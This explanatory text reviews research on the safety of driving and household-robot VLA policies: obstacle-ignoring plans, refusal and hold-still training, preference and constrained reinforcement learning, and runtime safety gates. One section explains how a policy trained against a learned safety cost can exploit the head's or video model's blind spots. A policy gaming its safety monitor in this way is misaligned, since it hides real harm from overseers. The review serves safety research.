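In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. This is weak evidence that the policy ignores hazards, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and none required braking. A good driver's plan wouldn't have depended much on the distance to them either.

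The use of speed history is more worrying given the collisions. Human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle at high speed, so, as in the earlier derivation, a policy can match recordings of their driving almost everywhere by continuing at its recent speed.

### Replanning as the car approaches

A plan that runs through an obstacle might not matter if the policy corrects it a moment later. Cercola and colleagues tested this in a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real drives from recordings. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in the car's lane and let the policy replan as it approached. Front collisions rose from 6 of 24 drives to 19 of 24. Repeating the drives without the added vehicle did not change the collision rate by a comparable amount. When the policy needed to act, stopping required a deceleration of at most 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking.

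Another version of the experiment inserts nothing into the scene. In 38 reconstructed drives, a vehicle was already ahead in the same lane, and the researchers either let it continue or stopped it at a position it had actually occupied. In 24 of these drives, the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. It hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of those 24, and never hit the vehicle when it kept moving. The policy slowed the car by about 2 m/s compared with the drive in which the other vehicle continued, so the hazard did influence its actions, but not enough to prevent these collisions.

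Cercola and colleagues found related failures in two other driving models. Senna, which states its driving decision in words, often described the stopped vehicle, but it chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was an obstacle. VaVAM, which receives no explicit speed input, entered obstacle footprints less often on recorded scenes but collided just as often in closed loop, and it left the road in most drives. These models differ from Alpamayo-1.5 in too many ways for the results to show a common cause.

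### Objects inserted into real drives

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that the 58.1% figure lacks, between a model's plans with and without a hazard in view. They rendered a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a parked car into real driving images, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. They placed the object where the car's front bumper would have been 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. They then scored the model's plans from the edited and original images against that object. The difference between the two scores is the object's effect.

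The table shows this effect as the percentage-point increase in the share of safe plans when the object is two seconds away. A plan is unsafe if it causes a collision or, on NAVSIM scenes, leaves the drivable area. The second dataset comes from NVIDIA and is similar to the Alpamayo models' training data.

| Model and dataset | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
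| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA data | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The Alpamayo models clearly react. With a standing pedestrian in the NVIDIA images, the share of safe plans from Alpamayo 1.5 rose from 2.3% to 38.0%. Most plans were still unsafe, but braking can reduce injuries even when it doesn't prevent a collision. When both plans ended in a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 cut the speed at contact by up to 10 km/h, while the other four models cut it by less than 2 km/h.

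A model shouldn't lose credit for collisions that no braking could have prevented. For a car travelling at constant speed v towards an object that it would reach in τ seconds, the distance is vτ and the stopping distance at deceleration a is v²/(2a). The car can stop in time only if

a ≥ v/(2τ).

At 40 km/h, the top speed in the benchmark, a car must brake at 11.1 m/s² to stop before an object half a second away and at 2.8 m/s² for one two seconds away. Theodoridis and colleagues treat a collision as unavoidable if braking at 8 m/s², about the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road, can't prevent it. Such collisions occur only at half a second, where they make up 22% of the NAVSIM cases and 28% of the NVIDIA cases. Leaving them out changes the measured effects by at most 0.2 points. The criterion assumes that braking starts immediately, but this matters little at two seconds because the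 cars had enough time to absorb a delay.

### Whether artificial scenes understate reactions

All of these obstacles are artificial in some way, so a policy might ignore them because they look unrealistic. The probe result from CARLA doesn't rule this out, because a policy could represent a rendered truck well enough for a probe to detect it and still respond to it more weakly than to a real one.

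Theodoridis and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector on their altered scenes, and it found 99.3% of the inserted objects, so they are at least recognisable. They also ran a test without insertions, using 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed only the speed given to the model, so that the car appeared to be heading for a collision. They ran this test on the three models that receive a single camera image, because one image can't show that the speed was changed. At 1.5 seconds before the collision, when braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough to avoid it, at most 1% of the plans were safe.

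With two seconds to go, however, 23% to 29% of the plans in these real scenes were safe, while the same models produced safe plans in only 2% to 6% of the scenes with an inserted car. This is probably partly because the cars in the real scenes were mostly slow, with a median speed of 12 km/h. Inserted objects may still make the models look somewhat less reactive than they are.

Simulator tests could also overestimate how often a policy would fail on the road, because an unfamiliar camera setup may well weaken its reactions. In the table, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.1 points with a crossing pedestrian in images from a camera setup like the one it trained on, but 8.7 points in NAVSIM images, which come from fewer cameras and have longer gaps between frames. The scenes and scoring also differ, however, and the result for stationary cars doesn't follow the pattern.

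These doubts affect the exact rates more than the overall finding. The single-image models failed with real vehicles at 1.5 seconds, and Alpamayo-1.5 hit vehicles that were already in the recorded scene. A test with a physical obstacle, such as a foam car on a closed track, would be more convincing, but none of these studies includes one.

### Written reasoning as a kind of safety head

Some driving policies generate a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they generate a trajectory. Developers train this text alongside the plan and can check its accuracy, as they can with the output of a safety head. Unlike the output of a simple head, the text is available to the planner when it generates the trajectory, but it may not influence the result.

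Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 samples with written explanations of what the human driver did. Removing motion and navigation information (the car's speed, past positions or navigation goal) lowered planning scores a lot, while removing the explanations made little difference. One model that received neither images nor explanations matched or beat the full version. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good plans preceded by written reasoning did not make the plans depend much more on that reasoning.

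Song and colleagues retrained the model for each version, so their results show that a model can plan about as well without the text, but don't prove that a model trained with the text ignores it. Replacing the text in a trained model tests that better, and Theodoridis and colleagues did this with both Alpamayo models.

Inserting a pedestrian usually changed the text to an instruction to slow down or stop, but most plans still led to a collision. Swapping the texts between the original and edited scenes affected the plans less than showing or hiding the object did. When the object was visible, however, plans were safer with the matching text than with the text from the empty scene. Giving Alpamayo 1.5 a fixed instruction to stop immediately raised its share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 points, but it still collided in more than half of the cases. For Alpamayo 2, no fixed text changed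 the result by more than 2.6 points.

Cercola and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they turned a stopped vehicle sideways at a fixed distance of 8 metres. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the image and how much of the lane's length it takes up, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

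Written reasoning therefore seems to act like a safety head that only weakly influences the action. A correct warning in the text is good evidence that the model has detected the hazard, but it does not reliably predict that the car will stop. The text can also be wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted stationary car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Some failures in those scenes may occur because the model did not represent the hazard correctly.

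### Household robots and different obstacles

A household robot should pass a baby more slowly and at a greater distance than it passes a trash bin. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots do this in simulated kitchens. The researchers placed one of 18 obstacles at the same point on a route and grouped the obstacles as living, fragile or robust, from most to least caution required.

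The motion index runs from −1 to 1. For each route and kitchen, the robust, fragile and living obstacles are compared in pairs. The score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. Suppose the robot leaves 40 cm beside robust objects, 55 cm beside fragile ones and 50 cm beside living ones. Only the fragile and living pair is in the wrong order, so the score is 1/3. The full index averages these scores over clearance and six measures of speed and smoothness near the obstacle. A robot that treats all obstacles alike should score about 0.

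In one test, Bae and colleagues compared what a policy's backbone represents with how the robot moves. They used GR00T N1.5, a VLA policy whose vision-language backbone stays frozen during robot training. They restored the backbone's missing language layers so that it could answer in words, showed it the robot's camera images, and asked for a suitable clearance and speed. Its answers scored 0.573. A linear probe on the backbone's features identified which of the 18 obstacles was present with 61.7% accuracy, against about 6% for guessing. The policy's motion scored −0.595, meaning it tended to be less cautious around living things.

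Bae and colleagues calculated the motion score from runs that all four VLA policies completed without a collision. Only 6 of the 35 combinations of route and kitchen had enough of these runs, so the score is uncertain. The verbal answers also depended on the restored language layers, which the action head never uses. The features may represent that the obstacle is a baby, while the association between babies and extra clearance is stored in those later layers. So the test shows that the action head receives information about the type of obstacle, but not that it receives an assessment of the danger.

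Some robots in the benchmark adapt better. In one framework, a vision-language model writes a short program that sets the robot's clearance and speed, and all eight models tested this way had positive scores, from 0.169 to 0.493. Because the settings appear in the program, Bae and colleagues could find the step at which the robot became less cautious. Qwen3.5-9B's settings scored 0.98 when the model was asked only for them but 0.45 when it wrote the whole program, and the resulting motion scored 0.38.

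Part of the loss occurred because the lower speed never took effect. The program slowed the robot only inside a zone around the obstacle, and the clearance setting kept the robot outside that zone. When the model chose the clearance first and then the zone, the speed setting took effect in 59% of tasks and the motion score rose to 0.58. A similar fault would be much harder to find in a VLA policy, which has no program to inspect.

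### Internal signals around visible harm

Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for changes inside three VLA policies as videos of household robots progressed from a hazard to visible harm. They used 1,200 clips from *ROBOSHACKLES* and 306 from *HomeSafe-Bench*. For each pair of consecutive sampled frames, they calculated how fast the features changed, δ, and compared this with the changes in calm parts of other clips:

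Q = √(Σ_j (δ_j − μ_j)²/σ_j²).

Here μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of feature j's changes in calm frames, with a small constant added to the variance to keep it from getting too close to zero. A high Q means the features changed in an unusual way.

Q peaked when the harm became visible, mainly in the vision and language parts of the networks and less in the action head. But things also move more at that moment. When Vo and Phung compared frames with similar amounts of motion and visual change, the difference in the vision and language parts shrank to about a third of its size. A glass breaking harmlessly in a recycling bin might raise Q as much as one breaking on someone's foot.

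They also reconstructed the positions of the gripper and the hazard in a simulator and checked the direction of each policy's first action. For most combinations of policy and dataset, the gripper moved mainly towards the hazard. After they excluded frames with uncertain geometry, the test covered 815 of 2,157 usable *ROBOSHACKLES* frames and 166 of 399 from *HomeSafe-Bench*.

Vo and Phung caution that unusual features don't establish that a policy recognises danger, and note that they didn't compare these actions with actions in calm frames. The study is consistent with policies registering harm and carrying on, but without that comparison it can't show what effect the harm had on the action. A gripper often has to move towards an object to do its task, so it might have moved the same way if nothing had gone wrong.

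### Loss in the features or in the action head

If hazard information doesn't affect the robot's motion, training may have weakened that information in the policy's features, or the action head may not have learned to use it. There is evidence for both explanations.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested whether policies respond to harmful intent by keeping the physical task the same and changing only the reason stated in the instruction, with a harmless reason as a control. The stated intent had no visible effect on whether π0.5 acted, since it completed the task about as often for harmful reasons as for harmless ones. OpenVLA-OFT failed whenever the instruction contained a reason, even a harmless one, so without the control its failures would have looked like refusals. *HazardArena* found that policies, like π0.5 here, carry out both the safe and unsafe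 versions of matched tasks.

Karne and Balaji also trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions at different stages of two model families. The probes were almost perfect in the original language and vision-language models. After robot training, their AUROC fell in both families, by 0.20 and 0.27 when the harm was only implied and by less when the instruction stated it outright.

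This result shows that robot training made the intent harder to read with a linear probe, but not that it erased the information. As in the example with the pan and the hand, a nonlinear probe might still find it, or it might have moved to layers the study didn't search. A simple classifier based on word counts also did nearly as well as the early probes, so those probes may have detected vocabulary more than intent. Both policies had also been fine-tuned on a narrow set of simulated tasks, and that fine-tuning may have caused more of the loss than robot training in general.

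An experiment on ReCogDrive suggests that the action head was the main problem for visible obstacles. Theodoridis and colleagues froze the model's backbone and trained only the action head for 276 steps, on a mix of ordinary scenes and scenes with inserted objects. When an object blocked the path, the target was to brake. In an equal number of scenes, the object stood beside the path and the target was to drive on, so the model couldn't do well by braking whenever a scene looked edited.

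Averaged over all distances, the effect of an inserted object rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. In the real scenes where only the speed had been changed, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, while the score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The backbone never changed, so its features must already have contained enough information to tell whether the path was blocked, but the action head had lacked examples of braking in response.

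## Using safety labels to change what the policy is trained to do

ReCogDrive began to brake for obstacles because its new training data gave braking as the target action whenever something blocked the path. A safety head's label marks a swing into the hand as unsafe, but doesn't include a target action for the arm, such as waiting or going around.

To change the motion itself, developers have to include the safety label in the objective that trains the actions. They can give the policy a safer action to imitate, train it to favour the safer of two recorded attempts, or penalise unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning, where it learns from the results of its own attempts.

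### Training a policy to refuse

*HazardArena* pairs each unsafe task with safe ones that need nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe task and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. A policy that can do the safe task has the skill to do the unsafe one, so it is easier to tell refusal from lack of skill.

Four VLA policies were fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks. As their success on these tasks rose during training, they also completed more of the matching unsafe tasks, although they had never seen an unsafe instruction. The early versions looked safe only because they lacked skill. A policy that can barely pick up a power bank can't put it on a cooktop either. The increase in unsafe completions therefore doesn't mean that training made the policies less cautious.

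The same problem affects any count of completed hazards, so *HazardArena* also records whether the gripper or the object reaches a critical position just before the harm. After safe-only training, the policy π0 completed 33% of the unsafe tasks but reached the critical position in 61% of them.

To teach the policy to refuse, a program generates a new training target for each unsafe instruction. In this target, the arm starts the task, approaches the relevant area, and returns to its home position before the critical point. The table compares training on safe demonstrations alone with training on an equal mix of safe demonstrations and refusals.

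| Policy | Training data | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Critical position reached on unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | Safe and refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | Safe only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | Safe and refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

Most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The researchers conclude that the policies had partly learned surface patterns. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby, refusal training cut π0's completion of unsafe tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%. Completion of the unsafe handover to the baby fell from 82% to 0%, so the confusion seen in simulation didn't appear. But the real test had only five unsafe instructions, so a policy could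 do well just by recognising the sentences.

The alternative in the same study leaves the policy unchanged. A vision-language model checks the instruction and image, and holds the arm still if they seem unsafe. Averaged over seven hazard categories, this judge had a recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but also a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It missed all the property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. Refusal training cut completions of that task on the real arm from 41% to 0%. The judge's rates measure its verdicts, not how often the robot did harm.

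### Holding still when there is no task

A robot should also stay still when nobody has given it a usable instruction. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six policies an empty instruction in simulation. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The likely cause is the training data, in which every instruction comes with a movement. Some developers also delete the steps in which the arm stands still.

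None of the six models stayed still when told in words not to move if they had no task. Jang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one, GR00T N1.7. In 15% of training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters, and set the target to zero arm motion for the whole action chunk. They ran this training with three seeds and compared the results with a policy trained on the same demonstrations without the replacements.

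When the instruction was empty, vague or meaningless, the new policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes and almost never touched anything. The comparison policy completed a task in 60.5% to 63.0% of such episodes. With ordinary instructions, the new policies succeeded 91.5% to 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the comparison policy.

The policies did not reliably stay still, though. Jang and colleagues count the arm as still if it moves less than 5 cm and touches nothing. Depending on the wording of the input, one seed met this standard in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, another in 25.0% to 81.0%, and the third in only 1.0% to 57.0%. The policies output tiny motions instead of exact zeros, and these add up. Over a 300-step episode, an average drift of 0.17 mm per step in one direction exceeds the 5 cm limit. The training loss scores each chunk separately, so such an error adds very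 little to it.

The policies also failed to hold still when an instruction named an object that wasn't there. Policies from all three seeds started moving every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as the comparison policy (63.5%). They had learned to recognise inputs that don't look like tasks, but not impossible tasks.

Even a policy that holds still may be unsafe. If the arm is already holding a hot pan over someone's hand, the policy should be trained to move the pan away from the hand, and someone has to work out which movement to use as the training target.

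### Preferences between two successful attempts

In preference training, developers let the policy attempt a task several times from the same starting point, label the attempts as safe or unsafe, and train the policy to make the safe ones more likely. Nobody has to write the safe motion, because it comes from the policy's own attempts.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a program that produces safety labels from simulator recordings. It checks up to eight kinds of rule, including limits of 200 newtons on contact force and 5 mm on how far the robot may move an object unrelated to the task. A rule doesn't apply where the task requires breaking it, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. On the LIBERO benchmark, each of the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of episodes.

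For the training experiment, Fan and colleagues ran 1,600 trials of the policy π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks. The policy completed the task in 1,577 trials, and 202 of these successes (12.8%) broke a safety rule, almost always by moving another object too far. Success labels alone would not distinguish the unsafe successes from the safe ones. The researchers paired safe and unsafe successes that began from the same state, which gave 607 pairs.

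The training method is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers also use for chatbots. For a safe attempt e⁺ and an unsafe attempt e⁻, let ΔL(e) be the policy's flow-matching loss on the recorded actions minus the original policy's loss on them. A negative ΔL means that the policy now reproduces the attempt more closely. The preference loss is

L_pref = ln(1 + exp{β[ΔL(e⁺) − ΔL(e⁻)]}) + αL(e⁺),

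with β = 200 and α = 20. At the start both differences are zero, so the first term is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training lowers the loss on the safe attempt by 0.005 and raises it on the unsafe one by 0.005, the first term falls to about 0.13. But the first term can also fall if the policy gets worse at both attempts, provided it gets worse faster at the unsafe one. In preliminary runs with larger values of β, the losses on both attempts did rise. The second term counteracts this by rewarding imitation of the safe attempt.

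The table shows results on 200 test episodes from new starting states.

| Training | Task success | Episodes with no rule broken | Successes that broke a rule, as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| Imitation of random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Imitation focused on the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% | 11.5% |
| DPO, average of three seeds | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% |

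Imitating only safe successes barely helped, probably because most of the policy's successes were already safe. DPO did better because it also uses the unsafe attempt, so the policy learns what to avoid from that starting point. The three seeds reached 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Two tasks accounted for 24 of the original policy's 29 unsafe successes, and DPO reduced that number to between 9 and 16. Tasks that had few violations to begin with changed little.

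This method works only if the policy sometimes succeeds safely. Of the 202 unsafe successes, 32 had no safe success from the same starting state, so they produced no pairs. The problem could be much worse on harder tasks. In one kitchen task that Fan and colleagues tested, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule.

### Adding a cost to reinforcement learning

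Reinforcement learning can discover a safe motion that is in neither the demonstrations nor the policy's usual behaviour. The standard formulation gives the policy a budget for unsafe behaviour:

maximise J_r(π) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t r_t] subject to J_c(π) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

Here r_t is the task reward at step t, c_t is the safety cost, and d is the budget. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The averages are over episodes that the policy generates, so training can lower J_c only by changing how the policy behaves, whereas it can lower a safety head's loss by making the head's predictions more accurate.

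Developers usually solve this with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which sets the price of safety cost in units of task reward:

min_{μ≥0} max_π J_r(π) − μ[J_c(π) − d].

They alternate between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price,

μ ← max(0, μ + α_μ(Ĵ_c − d)),

where Ĵ_c is the average cost measured in recent attempts and α_μ is a step size. If the robot exceeds its budget, the price rises. The budget limits only the average, so a policy can meet it and still hit someone's hand badly in a few episodes.

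*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a mobile robot in simulated homes. (SafeVLA-Bench is a separate project.) The cost comes from rules in the simulator, not from a learned head. Each violation, such as knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove, adds 1 to the cost. Compared with FLaRe, an earlier method that used reinforcement learning only to improve task performance, SafeVLA lowered the total cost across three types of task by 83.58% and raised average success from about 78% to 81%. It became the usual baseline for later methods.

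### From contact labels to a policy update in SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* replaces the simulator's cost with the output of a safety head, and the simulator itself with a video model that predicts what the cameras would see. The researchers train the head on the simulated contact labels described earlier. The head has about a million weights. It takes the video model's features and a proposed chunk of eight actions as input, and outputs a probability of contact for each action.

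During policy training, the VLA policy proposes 16 trajectories from the same starting point, and the video model imagines each one. A separate classifier scores task progress. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision isn't lost among hundreds of safe steps. The code then measures how far each trajectory is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and combines the two results:

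advantage = (relative reward) − μ(relative cost).

Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a trajectory swings the pan quickly past the hand, so its reward is 1 standard deviation above average and its cost is 2 standard deviations above. Its advantage is 0.6 when μ = 0.2, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the swing, but raising μ to 0.6 lowers the advantage to −0.2 and makes the swing less likely.

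The starting value of μ matters because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. The step size is 0.05, so if the average cost is 0.1 away from the budget, μ changes by at most 0.5 in 100 updates. On one task, success without contact was 38% when μ started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2, and 26% when it started at 0.6.

The next table compares the policy before reinforcement learning with three ways of training it further. WMPO also trains in a video model but uses only a task reward. "Near" means the obstacle is close to the target object, as it was in training, while "far" means it is farther away but in the robot's path. The contact rates are averages of the paper's results for 16 tasks.

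| Policy | Obstacle | Task success | Success without contact | Episodes with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Near | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| WMPO | Near | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| SafeVLA | Near | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% |
| SafeDojo | Near | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning | Far | 52.1% | 43.4% | 29.4% |
| WMPO | Far | 55.8% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
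| SafeVLA | Far | 56.5% | 49.5% | 24.1% |
| SafeDojo | Far | 57.0% | 49.6% | 26.3% |

The contact rates suggest that the safety cost makes the robot avoid obstacles. WMPO completed more tasks than the original policy but touched the obstacle about as often, while SafeVLA and SafeDojo, which both use a safety cost, touched it less. SafeDojo succeeded without contact more often than SafeVLA, mostly because it completed more tasks. With near obstacles, about 17% of each method's successes involved contact.

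In a more direct test on a single task, removing SafeDojo's safety head lowered success without contact from 48% to 38%. On a real robot, SafeDojo completed 70% of 50 trials without contact, compared with 36% for SafeVLA.

### A critic that looks ahead in ShieldVLA

Tayal and Nambi argue that a single price for the whole task makes the robot too timid where it is safe and not careful enough where it isn't. Their method, ShieldVLA, trains a safety critic Q(o, A) to estimate the smallest safety margin ahead if the robot takes action A. The margin ℓ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and comes from the rescaled VLM ratings described earlier. The critic's training target is

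y = (1 − γ)ℓ(o) + γ min{ℓ(o), Q(o′, A′)},

where o′ and A′ are the next observation and action. Suppose the margin is 0.5 now, but the critic gives the next step a value of −0.2 because the pan is about to reach the hand. With γ = 0.95, the target is −0.165, so the critic learns to give a negative value before anything has gone wrong.

The critic then determines which objective trains the policy. If Q is above a small threshold, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and adjusts the action in the direction that raises Q fastest. The gradient of Q passes through the critic's action input and into the policy, so a label about danger determines a direction of movement. The robot doesn't need the critic after training.

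In the comparison below, success means reaching the goal without any violation, and cost is the total safety cost per episode.

| Environment | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Home navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetching objects at home | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
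| Reaching with a robot arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better than the baseline in all five environments. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but their table gives about 48% if each environment counts equally. The baseline's success rate is lower here than in its original paper, partly because an episode with any violation doesn't count as a success.

On the wheeled robot, using the same critic as an ordinary penalty gave a safety cost of 7.80, close to ShieldVLA's 6.90, but a success rate of only 33%, compared with ShieldVLA's 54%. Switching between objectives, as ShieldVLA does, therefore seems to help the robot finish its task more than it helps it avoid violations.

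The second test replaced the VLM ratings with a simple collision label. The cost on the wheeled robot fell further, to 2.80, but success dropped to 31%. The robot arm showed the same trade-off. But in the fetching task, the collision label gave higher success (60%) and a higher cost (7.14), so neither label was better in every task.

### How a policy can exploit a learned cost

Training a policy against a learned cost treats an unsafe motion as safe if the head scores it as safe. Suppose the kitchen robot makes 100 motions near a hand, and 40 of them hit it. The head flags 36 of the 40, a recall of 90%, and misses the other four because the pan hides the hand from the camera. It correctly gives the 60 safe motions low scores.

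If training removes the 36 flagged motions and leaves the rest in proportion, 4 of every 64 motions will hit the hand, or about 6%, down from 40%. The head misses all of these remaining hits, so its recall on the new policy is zero. If the motions that hide the hand behind the pan are also the quickest, the task reward will favour them, and further training could raise the hit rate again while the predicted cost stays near zero.

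A high AUROC measured before policy training doesn't rule out the policy learning to exploit the classifier's mistakes. SafeDojo's head reached between 0.91 and 0.97 on data held out from its own training, but its policy can also exploit mistakes in the video model, for example by choosing motions for which the model fails to show a collision. Freezing the head keeps it from changing during policy training, but the policy can still learn behaviour that the head scores incorrectly. ShieldVLA keeps retraining its critic on the policy's latest behaviour, which helps with new situations, but the VLM that supplies the ratings stays frozen, so the critic can learn the same rating errors again.

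The best protection is to measure violations with something the policy wasn't trained against. *SafeDojo* does this by counting actual contacts in a simulator and on a real robot. In one of its runs, the predicted cost ended at 0.101, well within the budget of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't show that the real constraint holds. The contact rates of 26% to 27% in the table support that caution, although they aren't in the same units as the predicted cost.

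SafeVLA uses the same simulator rules to compute its training cost and to test the policy. The policy can't exploit a classifier's errors because there is no classifier, but it could still do harm that no rule covers. Fan and colleagues also use one scorer for training and testing, so a policy that learned to push objects 4.9 mm instead of 5.1 mm would count as safer. For ShieldVLA, collision counts from the simulator would be a separate check, but a cost based on the VLM's ratings would not.

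### Labels needed, safety gained and task success lost

The table below compares results without and with each method. The rows use different tasks and definitions of harm, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Labels needed | Unsafe behaviour | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal targets (π0) | Unsafe instructions with retreat motions | Hazardous tasks completed: 33% to 4% | 36% to 36% |
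| Hold-still targets (GR00T N1.7) | Inputs that specify no task | Uninstructed tasks completed: 60.5–63.0% to 0% | 92.5% to 91.5–95.0% |
| Preferences (π0.5) | Safe and unsafe successes from the same start | Episodes with a rule broken: 15.0% to 9.2% | 99.5% to 98.7% |
| Learned cost (SafeDojo, near obstacles) | Contact at every step | Episodes with contact: 36.1% to 27.3% | 52.1% to 64.5% |
| Learned critic (ShieldVLA) | One label per episode, plus VLM ratings | Average cost: 28.0 to 3.7 | Success without violations: 22% to 50% |

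None of these methods reduced task success much on average, although the increases for the last two came partly from training with a task reward. New action targets had the clearest effect, probably because the instruction reveals the hazard and the correct response is nearly always the same. Avoiding an obstacle is harder to teach this way because the right motion depends on where everything is.

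The methods also differ in how much unsafe behaviour they need to observe. Refusal targets need none, because a program can write them. The preference pairs drew on 170 unsafe successes, and SafeDojo used 750 collision trajectories for each group of tasks. In the SafeDojo experiments, training SafeVLA on one such group produced 4,282 unsafe trajectories, which would be physical accidents if the robot learned outside a simulator.

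## Using the head's output to block, undo or replace actions

Policies still make some unsafe motions after safety training. The policy in *SafeDojo*, for example, touched a nearby obstacle in about a quarter of episodes. A gate can catch some of these motions by checking each action chunk before the arm executes it.

### One control cycle

Suppose the policy proposes swinging the pan past a person's hand, and the head gives this chunk a score of 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5. The controller rejects the chunk. It can then stop the arm, move it back the way it came, request another chunk from the policy, or alter the proposed one. The cameras then record the new scene and the cycle starts again.

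The benefit depends on what the controller does instead. Let q(o, A) be the probability that chunk A breaks the safety condition from observation o. If the controller executes B in place of A, the risk falls by

q(o, A) − q(o, B).

If the swing has a 60% chance of touching the hand and standing still has a 5% chance, stopping lowers the risk by 55 points. If the person is about to reach under the pan, standing still might have a 50% chance, and stopping lowers the risk by only 10 points. A gate that scores only the proposed chunk can't tell these cases apart, because the swing's risk is 60% in both.

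Controllers also differ in how much of an approved chunk they execute before the next check. Liu and colleagues' two-armed robot executes only the first of 16 actions and scores new chunks ten times a second. Shan and colleagues' simulated robot executes all 16, which takes about a second. If a hand enters the scene just after a check, the gate can't react until the next check.

### Two thresholds instead of one

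With a single threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.48, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.52 in successive cycles would make an arm carrying hot oil start and stop repeatedly, which could spill the oil. Hysteresis prevents this by using a higher threshold for blocking than for resuming. Liu and colleagues block above 0.85 and resume only at or below 0.30. A score of 0.5 therefore lets a moving arm continue but keeps a blocked arm from resuming its task.

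Their controller also slows the arm when the score is between the two thresholds, to 41% of the commanded speed at a score of 0.5. The speed still drops abruptly from 100% to 65% at the lower threshold.

In tests on one policy, removing hysteresis raised the share of blocked control steps from 10% to 22%, but raised the collision rate only from 25% to 27%. Hysteresis seems to save time more than it prevents collisions.

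### When stopping is unsafe

A stopped arm still holds its object. If that object is a hot pan above someone's hand, the person is still in danger, more so if the handle is slipping.

Stopping also leaves the task unfinished. *SafeLoop* tested a version that halted the robot whenever its predictor detected risk, and success fell to nearly zero. The unprotected policy, π0, completed 59.4% of its runs, so the predictor must have raised an alarm in almost all of those. At most 51% of all runs contained a hazard, so some alarms were false. A false alarm ends the run if the robot halts, but only delays it if the robot backs up and tries again.

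Backing up can also be dangerous, because someone may be standing behind the arm. *SafeLoop* handles this by planning a path, checking it for collisions, and cancelling the retreat if it finds no valid path. In simulation, Shan and colleagues' controller instead keeps the gripper closed while the arm retreats, and stops the robot after three rejected chunks in a row.

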